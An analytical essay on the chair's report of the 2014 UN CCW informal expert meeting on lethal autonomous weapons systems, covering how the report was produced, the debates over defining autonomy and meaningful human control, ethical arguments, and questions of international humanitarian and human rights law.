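# Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel's report on the 2014 UN meeting on autonomous weapons, and what followed

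## How the report came to be written and what standing it had

The *Report of the 2014 Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* is a four-page United Nations document from June 2014. The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel issued it after chairing the first meeting of governments on weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. That November, he submitted it to the states that had requested it. It is a chair's report, so he alone was responsible for its contents and no government adopted it.

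The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had asked for the report. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons judged excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its attached protocols contain the bans on particular weapons. Protocol IV, of 1995, comes up repeatedly in this history because it banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* (2014) put the membership at 117 states in May 2014, and the United States' *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014) put it at 118 by November. The members, or High Contracting Parties, meet once a year to decide the next year's work. They decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision.

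The CCW called its subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), a term with no internationally agreed definition, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2014) noted in the report on its own expert meeting that March. The ICRC is the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of armed conflict. In May, the Dutch delegation described the core of the matter as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human supervision or intervention. Most delegations took the term to mean future weapons, and France expressly excluded automated and remotely controlled systems already in service. Vincent Boulanin and Lina Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, report that France liked the word "lethal" because it separated human targets from other targets. The ICRC answered that lethality depends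 on how someone uses a weapon and how vulnerable the victim is.

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Governments first discussed the subject as a human rights question. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots to the Human Rights Council. Campaigners had already drawn attention to the issue. Human Rights Watch had published a long report on such weapons in November 2012, and about half a year later a coalition of organisations had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a pre-emptive ban. In *Report on Activities*, the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2014), counts twenty states that replied to Heyns in the debate. Several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the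 matter.

The choice of forum mattered because discussion in the Human Rights Council starts from the right to life, and states there can settle a disagreement by voting. Discussion in the CCW starts from the law of war, and each of the states most likely to build such weapons holds a veto. Russia later praised the CCW for letting states weigh humanitarian concerns against military ones. Austria and Brazil accepted the CCW but insisted that its talks should not stop other UN bodies from acting.

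In October 2013, at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York, Simon-Michel proposed that "an appropriate disarmament forum" discuss autonomous weapons. Wareham reads this as a signal that France would seek a mandate from the CCW, whose next annual meeting Simon-Michel was about to chair. The provisional agenda for that meeting (United Nations, 2013) contained no item on autonomous weapons. Its items included mines, compliance, the sponsorship programme and, near the end, "Other matters".

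*CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Mia Gandenberger, 2013), written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, describes the negotiations. On Monday 11 November, Simon-Michel proposed a draft mandate for a three-day informal meeting, which became four days by the end of the week. At India's request, the mandate tied the discussion to "the objectives and purposes" of the convention. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies". Israel and the United States refused, and China then suggested adding "existing" next to "emerging". China, Russia and Belarus also wanted different dates. The decision included none of the changes that Cuba, China, Russia and Belarus wanted, but none of them blocked it.

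The dispute over the word "emerging" mattered because a mandate that covered existing technologies would have invited questions about weapons that some members already had in service. Limiting the mandate to "emerging" technologies let governments talk about machines that nobody admitted to building. That probably made agreement easier, but it also made the May discussion speculative, which several delegations complained about.

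### What the mandate asked for

The High Contracting Parties adopted the two-sentence mandate on 15 November 2013. Under its first sentence, the chairperson would convene an informal four-day meeting of experts to discuss the questions that "emerging technologies" in the field of LAWS might raise. The participants had no authority to negotiate a text or agree on conclusions. The mandate for the 2016 meeting, reproduced by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, also allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus.

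Under the second sentence of the mandate, the chairperson was to submit a report to the 2014 annual meeting "under his own responsibility", "objectively reflecting the discussions held". These phrases are in slight tension, because he could choose the wording himself but had to reflect the discussions objectively. The mandate did not assign anyone to check whether he had done so, and a government that disliked the report could only state its objections.

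The "his" also meant a particular person, Simon-Michel. UNODA records that he chaired the November 2013 meeting, so the members knew who they were entrusting with the report. They must have found the arrangement tolerable, since UNODA gives nearly the same wording, with "his or her", in the mandate for the 2015 meeting under the German ambassador Michael Biontino.

### Four days in May

Simon-Michel did not run the whole meeting himself. Four "friends of the chair", diplomats who help a chair by taking over part of the work, led the sessions on technology, ethics and law. The agenda of the CCW (2014) and Wareham's account together give this division:

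| Session | In the chair |
|---|---|
| General debate, 13 May | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France |
| Technical issues, 13 and 14 May | Michael Biontino, Germany |
| Ethics and sociology, 14 May | Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, Brazil |
| International humanitarian law, 14 May | Aya Thiam Diallo, Mali |
| Other areas of international law, 15 May | Yvette Stevens, Sierra Leone |
| Operational and military aspects, 15 May | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France |
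| Wrap-up and conclusion, 16 May | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, France |

Each thematic session opened with short talks by outside experts, and then governments, the Red Cross and registered organisations could ask questions or make statements. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Michael Møller (2014), acting head of the UN's Geneva office, welcomed the delegates and praised these open rules. He also urged them to take "bold action" and follow the example of the blinding-laser ban. Simon-Michel set delegates the more modest aim of getting to know the subject better.

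UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) reports record attendance, but sources disagree slightly on the number of states. Wareham gives 87 in one place and 86 in another, counting 74 parties and signatories and 12 observers for the lower figure. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also gave 87 on the day the meeting closed, but its breakdown of 71 and 12 adds up to only 83. Simon-Michel added four missing states to the draft report's list of participants that same afternoon, which may explain the gap. Another two dozen states registered but did not attend.

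The sharpest complaint about the format was that all 18 experts were men. Norway objected in the general debate, and so did Jody Williams, the Nobel peace laureate. The first woman to speak from the podium was Ambassador Diallo, who was chairing on the second afternoon. Heyns, the only one of the 18 from an African institution, spoke in a personal capacity and asked for more women and more people from the Global South. The experts' talks set the terms of the discussions that the chair had to report, so a narrow panel could narrow the report as well. Human Rights Watch also told the meeting that some legal experts disagreed with all three speakers on the first legal panel.

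### From draft to UN document

The last day left little time for drafting. In the morning the friends of the chair summed up their sessions, Simon-Michel did the same for the military session, and 26 states spoke. After a scheduled two-hour lunch break, Simon-Michel circulated a preliminary version of the report. He must have had most of it ready before the morning's statements, though it did cover their main theme, the wish of many delegations to continue.

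According to Wareham, delegates then read the draft, and Simon-Michel announced two corrections, adding the word "informal" to the title and four missing states to the list of participants. Nobody debated the substance, which was the CCW's normal practice with a text for which the chair alone is responsible. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists only two delegations, Belarus and Poland, between the chair's opening and closing remarks in that session, which finished an hour early.

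The omission of "informal" from the title mattered because an informal meeting commits its participants to less than a formal one. A title without the word could have led readers to think that governments had begun an official process on the weapons, which they had not yet decided to do.

Boulanin and Grip cite the final version as CCW/MSP/2014/3, dated 11 June 2014, with Simon-Michel as its author. The number indicates that it was a paper for the next annual meeting, which Ambassador Remigiusz Henczel of Poland chaired on 13 and 14 November 2014, according to UNODA. Simon-Michel presented his findings there, and the members then had to decide whether to continue the discussions.

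### What a chair's report can and cannot do

When states adopt a text by consensus, each of them has to accept every sentence, and any sentence can later be cited against any of them. The CCW's later Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, a more formal body, produced such a text in 2017. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists among the group's conclusions that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. Simon-Michel could not commit governments in this way. He could report what delegations had said, and a government that disagreed lost nothing by keeping quiet.

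Five states (Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan) called for a ban during the meeting. Simon-Michel listed a ban among the options that delegations had raised, alongside exchanging information, developing best practices and a moratorium on research. Because the report did not need consensus, a single opponent could not insist on deleting the ban option, and supporters of a ban could not remove the argument that existing law was enough. For a first meeting on a subject that few governments had a policy on, this was arguably more useful than a negotiated text, which would have obscured or omitted disagreements that the report recorded.

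The 2014 report also could not fail for lack of agreement among states, as a negotiated report can, because it was planned from the start as a chairperson's summary. In 2021 the Group of Governmental Experts could not agree on the report it was due to give the CCW's review conference. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) describes the chairperson's summary that appeared instead.

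The drawback was that the report was vague. Simon-Michel wrote of "many delegations" and "some" without naming them. The Arms Control Association quotes his remark that the meeting "had contributed to forming common understandings, but that questions still remained". Hardly anyone could object to that, but it doesn't specify what the common understandings were or who shared them. To find out, a reader has to go back to the individual statements, which the UN put online as texts and recordings.

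Such wording is also easy to overread. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014) found in the report an "emerging consensus" around meaningful human control, the idea that people must keep substantial control over individual attacks, and Wareham used the same phrase. Yet both also report that Simon-Michel wrote that many thought the notion useful and that others wanted to study it further. Wareham adds that India and the United States seemed hesitant. Support from many is far short of consensus in a body where one state can block a decision.

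### Chair and ambassador

Simon-Michel was still France's ambassador while he chaired the meeting and wrote the report. On the first day, France gave a statement on the technical questions under his name, arguing that autonomy means the absence of human supervision and that writing a definition would be premature. In his report as chair, he wrote that most delegations thought it too early to agree on a definition. That may well have been accurate, since the United States and Russia were also wary of definitions, but "most" was his own count and it favoured the French position.

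The moratorium is a better test, because Simon-Michel's role as chair conflicted with France's position. Austria proposed a freeze on testing and developing the weapons. France openly opposed this because it said a freeze would hamper civilian research on the same technologies. A chair who wanted to help France could have left the proposal out of a four-page summary, and few would have noticed, but Simon-Michel included a moratorium in his list of options. Wareham summarises this option as a moratorium "on research", which is closer to what France feared than to Austria's proposal, though other speakers may have used those words.

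The choice of speakers raises a similar question, because three of the 18 experts worked for French public bodies. Two were roboticists at the national research centre, CNRS, and the third was Lieutenant Colonel Olivier Madiot of the French armed forces, who spoke in the military session that Simon-Michel chaired. But at least as many experts came from American institutions, and the experts disagreed with each other in public, most plainly when the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated the merits of the weapons.

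A subtler risk, which had little to do with French weapons policy, was that Simon-Michel had a stake in the meeting's success, because he had proposed its mandate, steered it through and chaired the meeting. At the close he told the press that there was "a real interest in continuing to explore the issue" in the CCW, and his report attributed a similar view to many delegations. The record supports him on this point, since no state that spoke on the last morning objected to further work, although China and Russia held back their positions until November.

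Some of the protection against bias came from how the meeting was arranged. Diplomats from four other countries ran most of the thematic sessions and summarised them in front of everyone before the draft report appeared, so delegates could compare it with the summaries. Campaigners also took detailed notes. In November, Simon-Michel's role as chair and France's role as a delegation were kept separate, at least on paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* lists him first in the debate on autonomous weapons, as chair of the experts' meeting, and France three places further down, as an ordinary delegation.

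## Autonomy, human control and military use: what the report records

Wareham gives the fullest account of Simon-Michel's report, using highlights that Reaching Critical Will selected. Boulanin and Grip quote a line from its technical part, and *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, by the British disarmament group Article 36, quotes its passage on human control. The summary below is based on these three accounts.

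### What counts as autonomous

According to Wareham's summary, Simon-Michel described autonomy in the technical part of his report as the capacity to select and engage a target without human intervention. He offered this as a description because most delegations thought it too early to agree on a definition. He added that some speakers wanted objective criteria for measuring autonomy, such as how well a machine perceives its surroundings and whether it can carry out pre-programmed tasks without further human action. Boulanin and Grip quote his line about "different levels of autonomy", which depend on how far humans are involved and on the weapon's environment, function and tasks.

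These descriptions don't fit together very well, because a weapon either selects its targets without a human or it doesn't, whereas "levels" suggest a scale with no obvious place to draw a line. The scale came from the experts who opened the technical session. Raja Chatila, a roboticist at CNRS, divided autonomy into collecting data through sensors, interpreting the data, deciding, and acting. A machine can have each of these capacities in a simple or a complex form, so he called autonomy a "relative notion". Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that people define autonomous weapons by the level of human control, by their complexity or by their tasks. He also warned delegates not to talk about machines as if they were people, because a weapon responds to inputs and doesn't make decisions. The United States made the same point twice during the week, saying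 that humans set the criteria and the machine matches its inputs against them.

France had the most demanding definition. Its delegation expected an autonomous weapon to operate without human supervision, act unpredictably and adapt to a changing environment, probably by means of artificial intelligence that could teach itself. Sweden thought there was a threshold above which a weapon counted as autonomous, but that it was hard to locate because automation and autonomy lie on a continuum. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested avoiding the problem by looking at the functions that worried people, such as choosing a target and deciding to use force. The ICRC agreed. It saw no clear line between automated and autonomous weapons and proposed studying weapons already in use with some autonomy in these "critical functions".

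Whether such weapons already exist depends on which approach is used. None existed under the French description, and there may never be many, since few commanders would want a weapon that acts unpredictably. Some already existed under the select-and-engage description. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) gives two examples of deployed weapons that work without a human approving each target: the Harpy, which circles over a wide area looking for something to attack, and a kind of sea mine that releases a torpedo. A government that owned weapons like these had a reason to prefer a narrow definition or to put off agreeing on one.

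There were also more innocent reasons to put off a definition. Canada found autonomy subjective, and Belarus noted that the campaigners' phrase "man in the loop" was hard to translate into Russian. But China pointed out on the last day that governments can hardly review weapons when they don't know which weapons they mean. Accounts differ on who wanted to wait. Boulanin and Grip write that Austria and Germany both hoped the meeting would produce a more substantive definition, while Wareham writes that Austria called the search for common definitions "premature".

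### The idea of meaningful human control

Governments unable to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons could perhaps still agree on what people had to do when using them. Article 36, a group named after the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, had been pressing this idea since 2013. UNIDIR credits it with coining "meaningful human control" in a commentary on British policy. Experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 had already warned against losing human control, and the US Department of Defense used the term in a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" and specified that people had to control each individual attack. On this view, somebody has to deliberate about the particular attack, so it is not enough for an officer to launch a weapon that then looks for targets by itself.

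Simon-Michel devoted two sentences to the idea. He wrote first that "many interventions stressed" that the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", and then that other delegations thought it "requires further study in the context of the CCW". Article 36 quoted these words from the draft of 16 May. The first sentence remained in the chair's report, and the group quoted it again from there in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014).

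Simon-Michel's sentence refers to "interventions", a term that covers any contribution from the floor, including the many made by campaigners and the ICRC. Reaching Critical Will paraphrased it as "many delegations", which sounds more like a count of governments. Simon-Michel may also have meant governments, since his next sentence begins with "other delegations", but his wording is ambiguous.

The case for the concept was largely practical. UNIDIR thought it gave governments a common language whatever their technical knowledge, and spared them from having to predict how robotics would develop. It also left room for ethical concerns that a purely technical or legal discussion tends to push aside. Article 36 added the political argument that, although only a few rich states might ever own advanced autonomous weapons, every state has an interest in how humans control attacks.

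The most common complaint was that human control was too vague a concept, which India said on the last day and Pakistan said too. Article 36 (2016) later replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments worked out which kind of control they required. In *Evaluating human control* (2013) the group calls the term a placeholder, though it sees a slight difference between the adjectives: "sufficient" implies a minimum, while "meaningful" arguably brings in human dignity. UNIDIR added that the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". This is a fair answer to India, but it also means accepting that the phrase was still undefined in 2014.

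Scharre, whom UNIDIR cites, raised a harder objection. He argued that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed at the meeting. Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, told delegates something similar. Supporters could loosen the standard until the existing weapons passed, but then some future autonomous weapons might pass too. If they kept it strict, they would condemn equipment that many armed forces had used for years. The ICRC's proposal to examine how people control today's weapons was probably the best way to find out how serious this problem was.

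UNIDIR also noted that people could disagree about what counts as human control. Some would say that a human controls a weapon by designing it to work reliably, even if nobody watches it attack, while others would insist that an operator approve every target. UNIDIR also found it unclear how anyone could keep control when an enemy jams the radio link, or when two advanced forces fight faster than people can follow. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, later called the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone spelled out what it meant in practice, and proposed judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. UNIDIR had considered limits on time and place in 2014, but doubted that limits on place would hold, because armies have always found new uses for weapons in places the designers never had in mind.

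Pakistan objected from the other side. It wanted a ban, and it feared that governments would settle for human control as a substitute.

### Was there an "emerging consensus"?

Acheson's editorial *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, in Reaching Critical Will's last bulletin from the meeting, describes the same "emerging consensus" in the report as Wareham and the group's web page do. The three texts share whole sentences, and their publishers belonged to the same campaign, so they amount to one reading. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), writing from outside the campaign, confirm a weaker version, that meaningful human control emerged as a major theme.

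Wareham names ten governments among those that stressed such control: Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Article 36's list of strong statements includes only five of these (Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland), and two of the five were still asking what the term meant, Switzerland in the general debate and Germany in the ethics session. Mexico spoke of "a significant level of human control", and France wanted humans to remain the only ones who decide. Acheson reports that Austria and Croatia argued strongly on the last morning for making the concept the basis of further action. Argentina, which is not on Wareham's list, called it a matter of "paramount importance".

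Biontino's summary of the technical session seems closer to the truth. He found "a widespread understanding" that people should always keep some sort of control, but no clear idea of what that control should look like. The shared understanding was a real result. Even the United States said that a human commander would not be comfortable giving up control. But the campaigners wanted agreement on a concept that could support a prohibition, and few governments had gone that far.

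The American delegation had doubts about the substance of "meaningful human control" as well as its wording. Under the 2012 US directive, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The delegation complained that "meaningful human control" left out much of what people do before an attack, when they develop, test, buy and deploy a weapon. The complaint has some merit, because careful testing may prevent more mistakes than a tired operator with a few seconds to press a button. But the American phrase also allows much more, because if the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, a commander could exercise it by choosing the area and the hour, and leave the individual targets to the machine, which Article 36 wanted to rule out.

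### Moral judgement and dignity

Wareham's summary of the ethical part contains two arguments against the weapons. The first is that machines lack the moral reasoning and human judgement on which respect for the law of war depends. Delegates doubted that a machine could respond to a moral dilemma, and asked whether anyone could program values into it. This argument is partly a prediction about technology, so better machines could weaken it. The second is that handing a decision over life and death to a machine offends human dignity, however well the machine performs.

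Peter Asaro, a philosopher and campaigner, told the ethics session that the laws of war depend on recognising the people whose lives are about to end, and that a machine cannot consider the value of a life. The Holy See worried that autonomous weapons would make war "too easy". Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur welcomed robots for dirty and dangerous work, but said nobody should use an armed one without a human in the loop.

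Governments were less sure that ethics gave a fixed answer. Canada suggested that what it called the "ugh factor" differs between societies and might fade as people get used to civilian robots. Germany also observed that people now accept things they once found unacceptable, but it did not want its society to get used to machines deciding over life and death before anyone had thought it through. The only figures on public opinion came from a poll of 1,000 Americans, which the political scientist Charli Carpenter presented at a lunchtime event. Article 36, whose delegation she belonged to, reports that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, and that people with military ties opposed them more strongly than the general public. Because the poll covered only one country, it can't show whether attitudes differ between societies, as Canada suggested.

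Simon-Michel also recorded a reply to the dignity argument, which was that a commander or operator would still make the decision to use force. The United States put this most directly, saying that weapons are tools and that humans remain responsible for deciding when and where to deploy them. The reply is convincing for a missile that an officer fires at a ship already in view. It is weaker for a weapon that searches an area for hours, because the officer has then decided that people may die there without knowing who or how many. Asaro could also accept that the officer is responsible and still object that nobody considered the life being taken.

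### What the weapons might be good for

The military argument began in the technical session, where two roboticists who had opposed each other for years held a debate. One of them, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain". He said robots could be faster and smarter than soldiers, and might behave more ethically and so save civilian lives. But he said armies should not deploy the weapons unless they could comply with the law of war, and he supported a moratorium, though not a ban, while researchers found out whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable.

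Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell soldiers from civilians. He added that no formula exists for weighing a military advantage against civilian deaths, and that this judgment takes an experienced commander. He also thought Arkin was wrong to imagine one country using a few well-made weapons in limited circumstances. Sharkey expected mass proliferation, enemies who adapt, and unforeseeable results when machines from different makers met. He proposed five levels of human supervision over targeting in place of a yes-or-no test of autonomy.

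Nobody spoke for a while afterwards. Then Jody Williams asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Much of the dispute was about whether to judge the weapons by what a careful army could do with them or by what armies in general probably would do. More engineering could settle only part of that dispute.

Three governments pointed to possible benefits of autonomous weapons. The Czech Republic expected the weapons to reduce military losses and assumed that armies would deploy them for their efficiency and lower failure rate. But it was willing to ban machines that search for and destroy targets with no human involved, as long as the ban exempted defence against aircraft. The United States mentioned greater accuracy, protection against attacks that come with little warning, and weapons that could switch themselves off at the last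 moment if circumstances changed. Israel argued that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers because they would be more predictable and free of emotion. It added that humans could restrict such a weapon to certain territory, targets and tasks, and program it to wait for instructions when a situation was unclear.

Israel's prediction conflicts with Simon-Michel's report, which lists a lack of predictability among the main risks. This argument over benefits partly repeated the argument over definition, because the two sides had different machines in mind. The French description made unpredictability part of autonomy, so a weapon that stays in a fixed area and requests help in uncertain cases would hardly count as autonomous.

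The other operational risks in the report were cyberattack, difficulty in adapting to a complex environment, and problems getting different forces' systems to work together. Simon-Michel wrote that the weapons could be "game changers", but also that some saw little interest in deploying them because armed forces need to keep humans in control. Wareham's summary of this part doesn't mention reducing civilian casualties, though Simon-Michel had told delegates that morning that the session had touched on it. Wareham, a campaign coordinator, wrote the summary from highlights that campaigners had chosen, so the omission may not be Simon-Michel's.

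The speakers with military experience showed little enthusiasm for autonomous weapons. Mark Hagerott of the US Naval Academy expected short-term benefits and a gradual loss of human control. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, thought the weapons would provide no new capability. Lieutenant Colonel Madiot said that nobody was planning to deploy them, and that they would be expensive and of little use in places where soldiers need to win over the population.

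Scharre was less reassuring. He counted 23 countries developing armed drones, and said that programmers were already writing code to cope with the speed of combat and with lost communications, the two main reasons for taking humans out of the loop. Someone must decide beforehand whether a drone that loses its link flies home, strikes a fixed target or defends itself. So armies had most reason to want autonomy where human control was hardest to keep. In his oral summary of the session, Simon-Michel mentioned the problem of what a drone should do when it loses its link.

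### The wording since 2014

The dispute over definition went on for years. In 2017, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 4*, the United Kingdom favoured calling a system autonomous only if it could understand a high level of intent and work out how to fulfil it. Norway preferred to define an autonomous weapon as one that can search for, identify and engage targets without human intervention. Russia worried about the conflicting definitions.

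By 2026 the gap was smaller. Sari (2026) quotes a recent description by the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts of weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operator. This is close to what Simon-Michel wrote in 2014, and it leaves out the French conditions of unpredictability and self-learning. It also partly answers the old American point that humans set a machine's criteria, because it depends on whether the operator intervenes, even if people designed and programmed the weapon.

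Governments have moved closer on the wording of human control than on what it means in practice. In 2019 the members of the CCW endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that the international consensus goes no further, since even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires. The draft text that the expert group's chair circulated in May 2025 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", Article 36's term, and replaces "meaningful" with something closer to the "appropriate" of the 2012 directive. The phrase includes a word from each camp of 2014, but it doesn't by itself settle whether it is enough for a commander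 to choose the area and the time.

Nearly every definition relies on the idea of selecting a target, but Sari finds no authoritative or universally accepted account of what selecting one involves. One lawyer could say that a commander who approves a class of vehicles has selected the targets, and another that the weapon selects the target when its sensor picks one truck out of a column.

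## Law, accountability and weapons reviews: what the report records

However governments defined these weapons, all participants at the May meeting agreed that states must develop and use them in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), according to Boulanin and Grip. The United Kingdom denied that the weapons would exist in "a legal vacuum", and Switzerland called IHL a "non-negotiable starting point". This position suited both governments that expected the weapons to comply and governments that were sure they never would.

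In Wareham's summary, the legal part of Simon-Michel's report mostly lists topics: compatibility with existing law, the Martens Clause, a possible accountability gap, human rights and weapons reviews. The oral summaries from the last morning show more clearly who disagreed about what. Ambassador Diallo of Mali, summing up the session on IHL, said that some delegates thought existing law was enough, some wanted a total ban, and others wanted to study the matter further.

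### Enough law, a ban, or more study

The experts on the first legal panel mostly defended existing law. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy said that "any weapon can be used unlawfully", so the risk of misuse was no reason to call these weapons illegal in themselves. Waxman thought a ban could have moral costs, because machines might make fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers. The main strength of this position is that it doesn't depend on predicting whether machines will learn to tell soldiers from civilians. If they never do, existing law already forbids deploying them among civilians, and if they do, a ban would rule out weapons that might save lives. Canada found the law sufficient for the time being, but offered to help draft regulation if the discussions showed a compelling need.

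Supporters of a ban doubted that general rules would restrain anyone. Belarus, which didn't call for a ban itself, made the same point. It said that if the existence of IHL settled the matter, states might as well disband the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. States had banned blinding lasers even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Egypt added that experience had shown it was better to ban a weapon before it existed than afterwards. A ban is also easier for outsiders to invoke than a broad standard, which every army interprets for itself. But this advantage is smaller for autonomy than for lasers, because the same drone may attack with or without human approval depending on its software.

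The case for more study was that nobody yet knew what the weapons would be like. China asked how anyone could judge the legality of weapons that did not exist yet, and the ICRC told the legal panel that its talks rested on "many assumptions and unknowns". Sweden thought that IHL effectively ruled the weapons out for now, but that better technology might change this. A government with that view had no urgent need for a ban and no reason to renounce the weapons permanently. But engineers keep developing the technology while diplomats study it, and a ban gets harder to negotiate once armies have bought the weapons.

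### Whether a machine could comply

International humanitarian law (IHL) has three main rules for attacks. Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians. It also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A sensor may recognise a tank quite reliably, but it is much harder to recognise that a man with a rifle is a farmer guarding his sheep, or that a soldier is trying to surrender.

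Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects it to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plans and may disappear within an hour, so judging proportionality takes more than counting the people on the bridge. Precaution requires attackers to check the target, choose the means that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. When a weapon is out of radio contact, only the weapon itself can detect that circumstances have changed.

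In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, Thomas Nash (2014), director of the group Article 36, argued that IHL obliges human commanders to judge the legality of each attack. The day before, Waxman had questioned whether compliance required anything that only human judgement could provide. Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, thought it technically possible that robots would one day distinguish targets as well as today's soldiers do.

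Much of this disagreement is about whether IHL requires only that attackers spare civilians, which a good enough machine could do, or requires that a person weigh each attack, which no machine could satisfy. The rule on proportionality supports Nash to some extent, because it refers to the harm an attacker expects, and a machine doesn't expect anything in the ordinary sense. But a commander might form that expectation when launching the weapon, and the rule doesn't clearly prohibit this.

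Sassòli said another advantage was that a computer would not commit crimes such as rape. Heather Roff, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), replied that rape in war is often state policy. Using machines that feel no cruelty would hardly stop a government from ordering atrocities.

The United Kingdom suggested that a weapon unable to follow the rules everywhere might still be lawful where no civilians were present, under a high level of human oversight. Roff answered in a later session that there are no unoccupied spaces, and doubted that an army could keep a weapon in one domain, such as the sea. Her claim about unoccupied spaces is probably true of most land, but less obviously true of the open ocean.

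Several speakers said a weapon must be predictable to be legal. Diallo said in her summary that weapons which proved unpredictable should count as illegal, and the ICRC asked how anyone could test a weapon adequately without being able to predict its effects. France asked what "predictable" meant. Its own definition of autonomous weapons included unpredictable action, so Diallo's condition would make almost every weapon that met that definition illegal. France, however, considered it too early to take a definitive stand.

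### Israel and Human Rights Watch

Israel wanted governments to assess each system separately. It told the May meeting that claims that autonomous weapons could "never" reach certain capabilities were "unfounded", because developments over ten to thirty years are hard to foresee. In November it repeated the point and warned against "sweeping, non-nuanced, clear-cut statements", as Boulanin and Grip quote it. Wareham's notes from the third morning show that Israel expressed a position in May, although Boulanin and Grip write that it did not.

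Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch called the weapons' inability to comply with existing law "a major problem" and adopting new law "the best solution". Her organisation didn't want to wait for each weapon to appear and then argue about it.

Israel had a point about assessing weapons case by case, because a system that shoots down incoming rockets raises very different legal problems from one that searches a city for people to attack. But in such assessments, a government's own lawyers usually review its weapon in private, and the people it might be used against have no say. A treaty would set the same rules for everyone, but governments would first have to agree on which weapons it covered, and they had just failed to agree on a definition.

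### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens. Under it, people whom no treaty protects in a given case are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The clause appealed to critics of autonomous weapons because no treaty mentioned these weapons. Brazil called it a "keystone" of IHL, and Heyns described the weapons as the "exact kind of situation" it was designed for.

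Melzer didn't consider the clause a binding rule, and Waxman thought it added no requirements to the rest of the law. The United States took it as a reminder that customary law applies where specific law is missing, and saw nothing in customary law against autonomy in weapons. It also warned that if public opinion could make a weapon illegal, the law would change every time opinion did. That objection is a serious problem for a ban based on opinion polls, but less so for one based on widely shared and lasting revulsion.

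The ICRC replied that the International Court of Justice had found the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in technology, and that the clause was customary law. The court wrote this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which it couldn't decide whether using them would be illegal in an extreme case of self-defence. So the clause may well be binding and still not be enough to prohibit a particular weapon. India seems to have thought something similar, since it called the clause an important reference point but possibly not an adequate filter for new weapons.

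### Human rights and the decision to use force

Simon-Michel also recorded a discussion of the right to life, human dignity, due process and protection from inhumane treatment. These belong to human rights law. Heyns reminded delegates that this law applies at all times and complements IHL in war. Mexico pointed out that governments could use autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, and Ireland mentioned law enforcement.

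In war a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no immediate danger, but a police officer may normally kill only to protect life, when nothing less will do. So even if a weapon identified enemy uniforms perfectly, that would not show that the police could lawfully have it. The United States regarded IHL as the relevant framework because it governs weapons reviews. That is reasonable for a treaty about war, but it leaves out the uses that worried Mexico and Ireland.

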